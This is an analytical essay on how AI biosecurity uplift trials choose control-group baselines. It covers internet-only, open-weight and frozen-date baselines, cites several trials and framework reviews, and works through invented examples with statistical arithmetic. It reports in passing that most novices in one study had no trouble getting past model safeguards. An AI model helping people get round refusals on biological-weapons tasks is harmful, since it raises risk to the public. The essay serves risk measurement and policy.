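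The individual tests show how much a ratio depends on the control group's score:

| Test | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

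AI helped most on the virology test when its effect is measured as a ratio, but the difference in scores there was the smallest among the three tests on which it helped.

On Long-Form Virology, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of what AI could add, because the control group had to read the paper but no longer had to find it. The evidence is weakened because the models did not receive the paper, part of the instructions was accidentally missing, and some models refused to answer. It is still consistent with the idea that giving the control group one good document can erase an uplift.

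The same models were associated with a large gain in answering questions but no clear gain in laboratory work. Both teams used the leading models of mid-2025 and control groups that had internet access but no AI, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. Answering a question requires information, while growing cells also requires dexterity and practice. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single chatbot.

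The table shows what each control group had:

| Trial | Participants | What the control group had | Result | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet with AI tools blocked, for eight weeks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet with AI search summaries avoided; a key paper for one test | About 17% with AI, 5% without | None |
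| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8–10 | Basic internet resources, for two days | Ratio of 2.53 | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, virus protocol | PhD-level experts, number not given | Internet, for four days | Ratio of 1.97 | Above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, virus protocol | PhD-level experts, number not given | Resources not specified, for three days | 6.6 critical failures | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures |
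| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, creative biology | 20 PhDs | Internet, for up to 20 hours over three days | Ratio of about 2 | Significant difference and some complete successes |

### When AI reaches the control group

A control group without AI is hard to maintain now that search engines show AI-written summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries with firewalls. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out. Anthropic does not say in its descriptions of its trials whether the control groups could see the summaries.

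Participants may also use chatbots secretly. Suppose that a share c of the control group uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does. Then

measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

If AI raises the success rate from 5% to 17% and 30% of the control group cheats by using it, the control group's success rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 17% = 8.6%. The measured ratio of success rates falls from 3.4 to 2.0. This contamination therefore makes a model look safer than it would if the control group had used only the internet.

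In the laboratory trial, contamination was probably small. Only 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted in an exit survey to using AI to study, in no more than a quarter of sessions, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. People who broke the rules may not admit it, but the researchers also blocked AI in the laboratory and barred participants from studying the tasks at home. Zhang and colleagues could record only what people did on the study's own platform. They argue that most participants on the written tasks were on-site staff who were paid by the hour and had nothing to gain from cheating.

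How the AI group uses the models also matters. In the laboratory trial, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per person, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Heavier users did no better at growing cells. On many of the other study's tests, the models alone outscored novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. A determined attacker who had spent months learning to use a model might benefit more than these volunteers did.

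Researchers can hide the group assignments from graders but not from participants, who can tell whether they have a chatbot. People who know they have the weaker tools may give up sooner. Hong and colleagues found similar levels of frustration and effort in both groups, which is somewhat reassuring. Over the eight weeks, however, the control group came to believe more strongly that AI would have helped them, while the AI group came to rate it as less helpful.

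### Adding a group with an older model

A control group limited to the internet gives a pre-AI baseline. To measure uplift over existing AI as well, a trial needs another group using an older or open-weight model. Anthropic has said it chose its control group because it needed to compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative—in this case, the internet". By 2026, another company's chatbot was about as accessible as a search engine, so the same reasoning now supports adding such a group.

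The creative biology trial in the Opus 4.6 card comes closest to this design. Anthropic split 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology into two groups, one with Claude and one with only the internet, and experts graded their reports on new biological methods. The Claude group scored about twice as high. Anthropic also compared people who used Opus 4.6 with people who used Opus 4.5, its previous model, and found no significant difference. The measured uplift therefore depends on whether the baseline is the internet alone or the model Anthropic already offered. It is unclear from the card whether the Opus 4.5 group came from the same 20 people or from an earlier round.

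"No significant difference" means little in a trial of this size. In the example from earlier sections, 2 of 100 novices succeed with the tools of 2021, 20 of 100 with the best open-weight model and 22 of 100 with a new model. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% level, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If 2% of participants succeed with old tools, 20% with an open-weight model and 22% with the new model, a trial needs about 40 participants per group to detect the new model's advantage over old tools, and about 6,500 per group to detect its advantage over the open-weight model. Any affordable trial would therefore almost certainly find the new model significantly better than old tools but not significantly better than the open-weight model. A developer that reports the second result should also publish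 the confidence interval, which shows how large an increase the trial could have missed.

Comparing successive rounds of the virus protocol trials cannot fill this gap. The Opus 4.6 group scored 0.52, lower than the Opus 4.5 group, but it had three days instead of four. The February card also gives the Opus 4.5 group's score as 0.61, while the November card gave 0.668, and it does not explain the difference. Measuring what a new model adds to an old one requires groups that work under the same conditions and have the same graders.

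None of these trials had a separate group with an open-weight model. With a closed model, the result would depend partly on the model's safeguards. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, although some of the questions may not have triggered any. If most novices can get past safeguards, a post-AI baseline should count nearly the full ability of existing chatbots.

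### Comparing a model with human experts

Developers more often compare a model's score on test questions with the score of human experts. This takes less work than a trial because the experts answer the questions only once, and the developer can then compare every new model with the same score. Experts averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic treats that score as a threshold, and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%.

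The control group's score measures how well novices do without the model, while an expert score measures how difficult the questions are for specialists. The virology results from Zhang and colleagues allow both comparisons on one test. Novices with AI scored 27.7%, which is 5.4 times the score of novices with the internet but only 1.25 times the score of the experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. Scoring higher than the experts does not show that a model would help another expert much.

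The comparison also leaves out the person who would use the model. For one set of 33 questions on biological weapons, Anthropic used the model's own performance to stand in for that of a novice using it, and set the threshold at beating experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17. But novices using a model can do worse or better than the model alone. On a molecular biology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, novices using models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

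Expert scores also stop being informative once models pass them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models now clearly outscore experts on most published multiple-choice tests in this field, although they mostly scored below them in early 2023. In its card for Opus 4, Anthropic described the virology test as saturated because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had outscored the experts. In the laboratory trial, novices using models that did well on such questions were no more likely than the control group to complete the core tasks.

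Some thresholds call for a comparison with experts. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can stand in for leading specialists, and California's SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance". A control group of novices cannot show whether a model meets either standard. The right comparison is with an expert's score, provided the test covers what the expert would do for an attacker, including noticing mistakes the attacker has not asked about.

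## Comparing risk claims made against different baselines

A developer can compare its model with human experts, with novices who have only the internet, or with novices who have another model. Each comparison can be sound, but a reader who wants to know which of two companies has the more dangerous model needs both claims on the same scale.

### Developer A and developer B

In an example with invented numbers, novices succeed at a harmful task 5% of the time using search engines and textbooks without AI. They succeed 15% of the time with the best open-weight model, 20% with developer A's model and 18% with developer B's.

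Developer A compares its model with the best open-weight model and announces an increase of 5 percentage points, to 1.33 times the baseline. Developer B compares its model with older tools and announces an increase of 13 points, to 3.6 times the baseline. Anyone who saw only the announcements would think B's model was more dangerous, but novices do better with A's.

| Compared with | Developer A's model | Developer B's model |
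|---|---|---|
| Older tools (5%) | +15 points, 4.0 times | +13 points, 3.6 times |
| Best open-weight model (15%) | +5 points, 1.33 times | +3 points, 1.2 times |
| Nothing (success rate) | 20% | 18% |
| Nothing (successes a year, at 0.1 attempts a year) | 0.020 | 0.018 |

If both companies had used the same baseline, the result for A's model would have been 2 points higher whichever baseline they chose, because subtracting the same number from 20 and from 18 leaves the same gap. A shared baseline also keeps the ratios in the right order.

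The result for these two models would depend on which company's rules applied. OpenAI compares models with the tools of 2021, so increases of 15 and 13 points could put both at the High level. Microsoft counts open-weight models in its baseline, so the increases would be 5 and 3 points, which might leave both below a dangerous level. Neither model would have met Meta's 2025 test of unique enablement, because 15 in 100 novices would succeed with the open-weight model anyway.

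The absolute figures assume one attempt every ten years by an attacker who uses the model in question. At that rate, attackers succeed once every 50 years with A's model and once every 56 years with B's, compared with once every 200 years with older tools. These figures rank the models correctly only because the example uses the same number of attempts for both.

Small trials would make the announcements even more misleading. With 100 people in each group, B would have about an 84% chance of finding a statistically significant difference from its baseline and A only about a 15% chance, so B would most likely report significant uplift and A would report none.

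### The same comparison a year later

A year later, the best open-weight model gives novices a 20% success rate and a new closed model gives them 24%.

| | Developer A's model, first year | New model, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 24% |
| Increase over the best open-weight model | 5 points, 1.33 times | 4 points, 1.2 times |
| Increase over older tools | 15 points, 4.0 times | 19 points, 4.8 times |
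| Successes a year, at 0.1 attempts a year | 0.020 | 0.024 |

The new model looks slightly safer than A's did when measured against open-weight models, but it is the most dangerous so far when measured against older tools. A developer's rule requiring stronger safeguards for any increase of 5 points over open-weight models would have covered A's model but not the new one, even though the new one leads to 20% more successful attacks.

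Both measurements are correct, but a reader who mistakes the effect of one release for the effect of AI as a whole will misjudge the trend as well as the ranking.

### Converting one claim into another

To express A's claim in B's terms, a reader needs one more number, the increase that the open-weight model gives over older tools:

A over older tools = (A over open-weight model) + (open-weight model over older tools) = 5 + 10 = 15 points

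Ratios are multiplied rather than added, so the same conversion is 1.33 × 3 ≈ 4. Neither developer would have the number comparing the open-weight model with older tools, because A did not test older tools and B did not test the open-weight model. Somebody else could measure it in a trial with the same task and similar participants, without either developer having to repeat its own trial.

A reader also needs the success rates themselves. A difference of 5 points could be a rise from 15% to 20% or from 60% to 65%. If a developer publishes both the difference d and the ratio r, a reader can work out the baseline rate:

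baseline rate = d ÷ (r − 1)

For B's claim, this gives 13 ÷ 2.6 = 5%. The method is unreliable when the ratio is close to 1, because rounding the ratio can then change the result a lot. If B had reported an increase of 3 points and "1.2 times" over the open-weight model, the true ratio could be anything from 1.15 to 1.25 and the baseline rate anything from 12% to 20%. Publishing the rate for each group, with the number of people in it, avoids the problem.

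### Where conversion fails

The arithmetic works only if both companies tested the same kind of people on the same task, with a known date and known safeguards.

Differences between users can reverse the ranking. Suppose that half of A's participants are beginners, who succeed 10% of the time, and half have laboratory training and succeed 30% of the time. The average is 20%. B recruits three trained people for every beginner. Its beginners succeed 12% of the time and its trained people 20%, for an average of 18%. A's model is more dangerous when trained people use it, but B's is more dangerous when beginners do. If both companies publish results for each skill level, a reader can recalculate the averages for the same mix of people. This isn't possible if one company tested only undergraduates and the other only people with doctorates.

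Outcomes are harder to convert. A harmful task usually has several stages, and the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each stage. If a model raises the chance at one stage from 25% to 50%, and a person has a 4% chance of getting through all the others, the overall chance rises from 1% to 2%. The ratio is still 2, but the difference shrinks from 25 percentage points to 1. Even the ratio stays the same only if the people who needed the model's help at that stage do as well afterwards as those who did not, which is doubtful because they are probably less skilled. Written tests are even further from the real outcome than single stages are, and the trials of mid-2025 models found large gains in answering questions but no clear gain in the laboratory.

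A phrase like "the best open-weight model" refers to a different model every few months. In the example, the best open-weight model improved by 5 points in a year, as much as the lead A announced. A developer therefore has to name the model and the date of the test. Claims based on older tools have a similar problem, because converting a comparison with 2021 tools into one with 2023 tools requires an estimate of what novices gained in between, including from GPT-4. None of the trials described in the previous section measured that gain.

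Safeguards cause the least obvious errors. Suppose that A tested its model with refusals switched off, while B's 18% came from its finished product. Without refusals, novices would succeed 30% of the time with B's model. One in five gets past the refusals, and the others give up on B's model and use the open-weight one. Then

success rate with B's finished product = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 15% = 18%

If the trial organisers had allowed participants only older tools when the model refused them, the success rate would have been 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The model and its refusals are the same in both cases, so a developer that reports the success rate with safeguards on also has to say what people could use when the model refused.

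*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper, argues that reporting results for only the pre-mitigation or only the post-mitigation version of a model can mislead. Its review of disclosures by leading companies found that they rarely evaluate both versions, do not use standard methods, and often report results too vaguely to inform policy. It recommends that companies give both sets of results to approved government bodies. With both, a reader could compare A and B without refusals (20% and 30%) and see that B's result depended mostly on its safeguards.

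### What reviewers have found in the frameworks

Most companies publish too little for anyone to attempt these conversions. The most detailed review is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

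They gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds, since most use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, so readers cannot compare the frameworks on an absolute scale either. Nine companies scored 10% or less for tracking risks outside their own models, such as the abilities of attackers. A company that compares its model with the current state of the world cannot keep that baseline up to date unless it tracks such risks.

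Stelling and colleagues also quote a baseline from Anthropic's May 2025 policy. Under that policy, safeguards were adequate if attackers were highly unlikely to get help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". Together with the 2023 baseline that the Frontier Model Forum reports, this suggests that Anthropic used one baseline to decide whether a model was dangerous and another, undated one to decide whether its safeguards were adequate. If "other available tools" included rival chatbots, the safeguards would have become easier to approve as those chatbots improved.

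The review team judged published documents, not what companies do, and gave credit for describing a process whether or not the process was good. It scored versions of the Anthropic and Meta frameworks that both companies replaced in 2026.

METR compared the same twelve companies' policies in December 2025 and identified nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, but a stated baseline is not one of them. Of the biological weapons thresholds that METR quotes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, only OpenAI's contains a year. METR's quotation from Google DeepMind includes the words "baseline without generative AI" in square brackets after "additional". If the bracketed words reflect Google DeepMind's own explanation, its threshold has a pre-AI baseline, which the phrase "additional expected harm" does not specify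 on its own.

Google DeepMind's framework has also become harder to compare with others. According to Stelling and colleagues, its February 2025 version set a threshold for AI research at a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, of the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress. A reader could compare that, at least roughly, with Anthropic's baseline of 2018 to 2024, but the September version refers only to "historical rates".

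Reviewers sometimes disagree about what a framework contains. Stelling and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's February 2025 version had no provision for using competitors' risk to justify deployment, and that the September version introduced one. Williams and colleagues trace the idea to the February version's sentence about other organisations' protocols, a sentence the Frontier Model Forum also quotes. The reviewers may differ on what counts as such a provision, since the sentence concerns safeguards in general rather than a particular deployment decision.

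Accounts of Anthropic's policy also differ. The Forum reports that Anthropic promised to keep "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer" if it ever lowered its own, but the passage that Williams and colleagues quote from the May 2025 policy contains no such promise. The Forum may have been quoting another passage or an earlier version. If specialists cannot agree on whether a policy is relative to competitors, ordinary readers are unlikely to be able to convert its risk claims to another baseline.

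The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index recommends quantitative thresholds to Anthropic. These would help only if the company also stated the baseline, because A's 5 points and B's 13 points are both quantitative but can't be compared directly when they are measured against different baselines.

### Risk creep

The Frontier Model Forum warned in June 2025 about "risk creep", its name for the boiling-frog problem. How fast the risk can creep depends on how companies state their limits. Suppose every company may release any model that gives no more than 1.2 times the success rate of the best model already available. Starting from 15%, five successive releases could raise the rate to 18%, 21.6%, 25.9%, 31.1% and 37.3%. If the limit were instead 3 percentage points per release, the fifth model could reach only 30%. A limit stated as a ratio allows larger steps as the risk grows.

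*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to "exponential growth" in risk. That description fits a limit stated as a ratio. A limit in percentage points gives steady growth instead, and in either case a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The paper accepts that a comparison with available models can be useful for measuring what a particular release adds, but it objects to letting a company release an open-weight model because the risk is only a little higher than that of its previous one.

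*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* classes the lack of comparable measurements as a shortcoming in implementation, not a gap in scientific knowledge, and assigns the problem to developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations. That classification is right for stating a baseline, which requires no new science, but too optimistic for absolute estimates of risk, which depend on facts about attackers that nobody has.

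### Naming the baseline

The easiest remedy is for developers to say whether their baseline includes existing AI models, which would take one sentence. Alaga and Chen propose this in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. In the example, readers would learn that A used a post-AI baseline and B used a pre-AI one, and would know not to rank the models by their announcements.

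Even if companies named their baselines, readers would still not know which model was more dangerous. A company could also choose whichever baseline made its model look safer, and choose a different one next time. Alaga and Chen evidently did not expect naming the baseline to be enough, because they also recommend that developers disclose more about the factors behind the risk and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

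A checklist would make it harder to use the label vaguely. Researchers who compare AI systems with people face a similar difficulty, because a "human baseline" can mean experts with a week to work or volunteers with ten minutes. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that human baselines need more rigour and transparency, and they provide a reporting checklist. A company could still complete a checklist selectively, but readers would notice a blank line more easily than an omission from a long report.

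### Reporting against both kinds of baseline

If companies A and B each reported an increase over older tools and an increase over the best open-weight model, readers could compare their results directly. A year later, readers could also see if one increase had shrunk while the other had grown. Neither company could make its model look safer by reporting only the smaller increase.

The cost of a trial depends on the baseline. In the example, B needs about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting its model's lead over older tools, while A needs about 900 per group to detect its model's lead over the open-weight model. The largest laboratory trial so far had 153 participants in total. Most companies would therefore have to report the comparison with open-weight models as a wide interval, or rely on cheaper written tests, which are weaker evidence about real attacks.

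The risk of selective quotation is a weaker objection to reporting both numbers than it looks, because companies can already choose which one to publish and critics usually can't obtain the other. If both were published, a company's marketing department would prefer to quote the 5 points and its critics the 15.

Companies that publish both figures still have to decide which one should trigger safeguards. A sensible choice is the increase over older tools, since a rival's release cannot shrink it. The increase over open-weight models can then be used to judge how much good withholding the model would do. Companies might then want to count models that their competitors are about to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that this could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so. A rule that counts only models available on the day of the test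 would avoid that.

### A shared frozen date

Developers could instead agree on one past date as a baseline. OpenAI's 2021 baseline and the 2023 baseline attributed to Anthropic are already tied to past years, though different ones. Any shared date would put A and B in the right order and let readers follow the trend from year to year. The choice of date would still affect the size of the increase, so companies that state thresholds in points would have to adjust them.

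The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed standards could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that a company could hardly maintain them without an industry-wide or international standard. It also objects that fixed standards don't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

The competitive objection is about safeguards, so it is much weaker if companies use the baseline date only for reporting. Publishing that a model adds 15 points over the tools of 2021 does not oblige a company to spend more on safeguards than its rivals do. The objection about unrelated changes is stronger, and to answer it a trial would also need a current control group without AI.

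In practice, nobody can fully recreate the tools of a past year. A public institute could avoid this problem by freezing its baseline at the present. It would have a group without AI attempt each important task, then keep the results along with the exact instructions, time limits and grading rules. Developers could then compare later models with the stored results at little cost. They would have to copy the original conditions closely, because results from a control group given two days are not a valid comparison for a trial that lasts four. The institute would also have to act soon, since each year fewer volunteers will have learned biology without using a chatbot.

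### A shared set of reference models

Open-weight models are a more stable baseline than the internet because a downloaded copy does not change. An institute could choose several, measure how much each helps novices, and keep the files for later tests. Meta already tests comparable models and publishes their scores next to its own, but it chooses the models itself. If every company used the same set, A and B could report their increases over the same model.

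The set would need regular updates, and each update would break the series unless the institute tested old and new models together. Statisticians handle the same problem when they replace the basket of goods in a price index. In the example, the links are

open-weight model over older tools + second year's open-weight model over the first year's + new model over the second year's open-weight model = 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 points

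The sum of the increases at each link is the total increase since the older tools, but errors build up along the chain. If each of three links has an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the total is about 3.5 points.

An old model can become more useful even if its original files stay the same, because people find better prompts, connect it to new software, or train it further on dangerous material. The institute would have to decide whether to keep those additions fixed too or retest the model with the best ones available.

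A public list of the open-weight models that help novices most would also be a security risk because attackers could use it. This may be one reason a company leaves a comparison model unnamed. The institute could publish its measurements under code names and give the models' real names to regulators and participating developers.

The warning in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* applies here if companies use the set to decide what they may release, because the limit would rise with every update. It matters less if the set only supplies a common unit for reporting. The Forum instead proposes, as a common practice, that developers promise to keep their safety standards as strict as the current ecosystem baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible. The information would be valuable, but a promise to match the ecosystem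 would not protect people if the whole ecosystem is lax.

### Absolute estimates

The most ambitious remedy is to estimate total expected harm, which removes the need for a common baseline. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards a company will apply. Aviation and nuclear power already use numerical risk limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites an American standard under which failures that prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. It also cites a British limit for nuclear plants, under which a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable.

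Cybersecurity is the most promising field for such estimates because attacks are common enough to leave records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine risk models of attacks such as phishing and ransomware against small companies. The paper estimates every factor first for a world in which attackers gain no significant benefit from AI, then again for a world in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. A Bayesian network, which models how the probability of each step depends on the others, combines the factors into a total.

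The total depends heavily on the assumption that every attacker uses the model. If only half of the attackers in the example used A's model and the rest used older tools, the success rate would be 12.5%, and there would be 0.0125 successes a year instead of 0.020. Two companies could reach different totals for identical models if they disagreed about how many attackers use AI.

Different assumptions about the number of attempts distort the comparison even more. If A assumed 0.05 attempts a year and B assumed 0.1, A would report 0.010 successes a year and B 0.018, so B's model would again look worse. Since nobody knows the true number of attempts, absolute estimates are comparable only if companies share their assumptions about attackers. Even a poor shared figure would rank the models better than each company's own guess.

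Experts would supply many of the inputs, and they can be badly wrong, as they were about the control group in the 2025 laboratory trial. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a check that others could copy, which involved sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of them deliberately falsified along with their supporting reasons. If a reviewer approves the false numbers, their approval of the others probably provides little assurance.

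Even rough absolute estimates would show whether total risk is rising, which comparisons with a moving baseline cannot. But for ranking two models released in the same month, absolute estimates add little to a comparison with a shared reference model and introduce much more uncertainty.

### A five-line disclosure

None of the larger remedies is possible until companies publish the basic facts about their comparisons. The five parts of a baseline (resources, date, users, outcome and safeguards) fit on five lines. Developer A's might read as follows, again with invented details:

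| Line | Developer A's entry |
|---|---|
| Resources | Group 1 used the internet and textbooks with AI blocked. Group 2 also had a named open-weight model. Group 3 had developer A's model instead. |
| Date | March 2027 for all three groups. The open-weight model was the best available on 1 March. |
| Users | Undergraduates in science with no laboratory experience, 50 in each group |
| Outcome | Completed the whole task within eight weeks: 2 of 50, 8 of 50 and 10 of 50 |
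| Safeguards | Refusals removed from both models. Developer A did not test the finished product. |

Readers could calculate every difference and ratio from the line on outcomes, and could see that the groups were too small to distinguish A's model from the open-weight one. With 10 successes among 50 people, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 31%, which includes the open-weight group's 16%. A company that had only given its model a written test would have to enter "none" for the number of people who took part, so readers would not mistake its score for a measurement of uplift.

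The public version might have to describe the task in general terms, since the details could help an attacker, and replace the name of the open-weight model with a code. A regulator or auditor could hold the full version. The five lines would let an outsider with the full version from both A and B find the missing 10 points and work out which model was more dangerous, though they would not make a company choose a demanding baseline.
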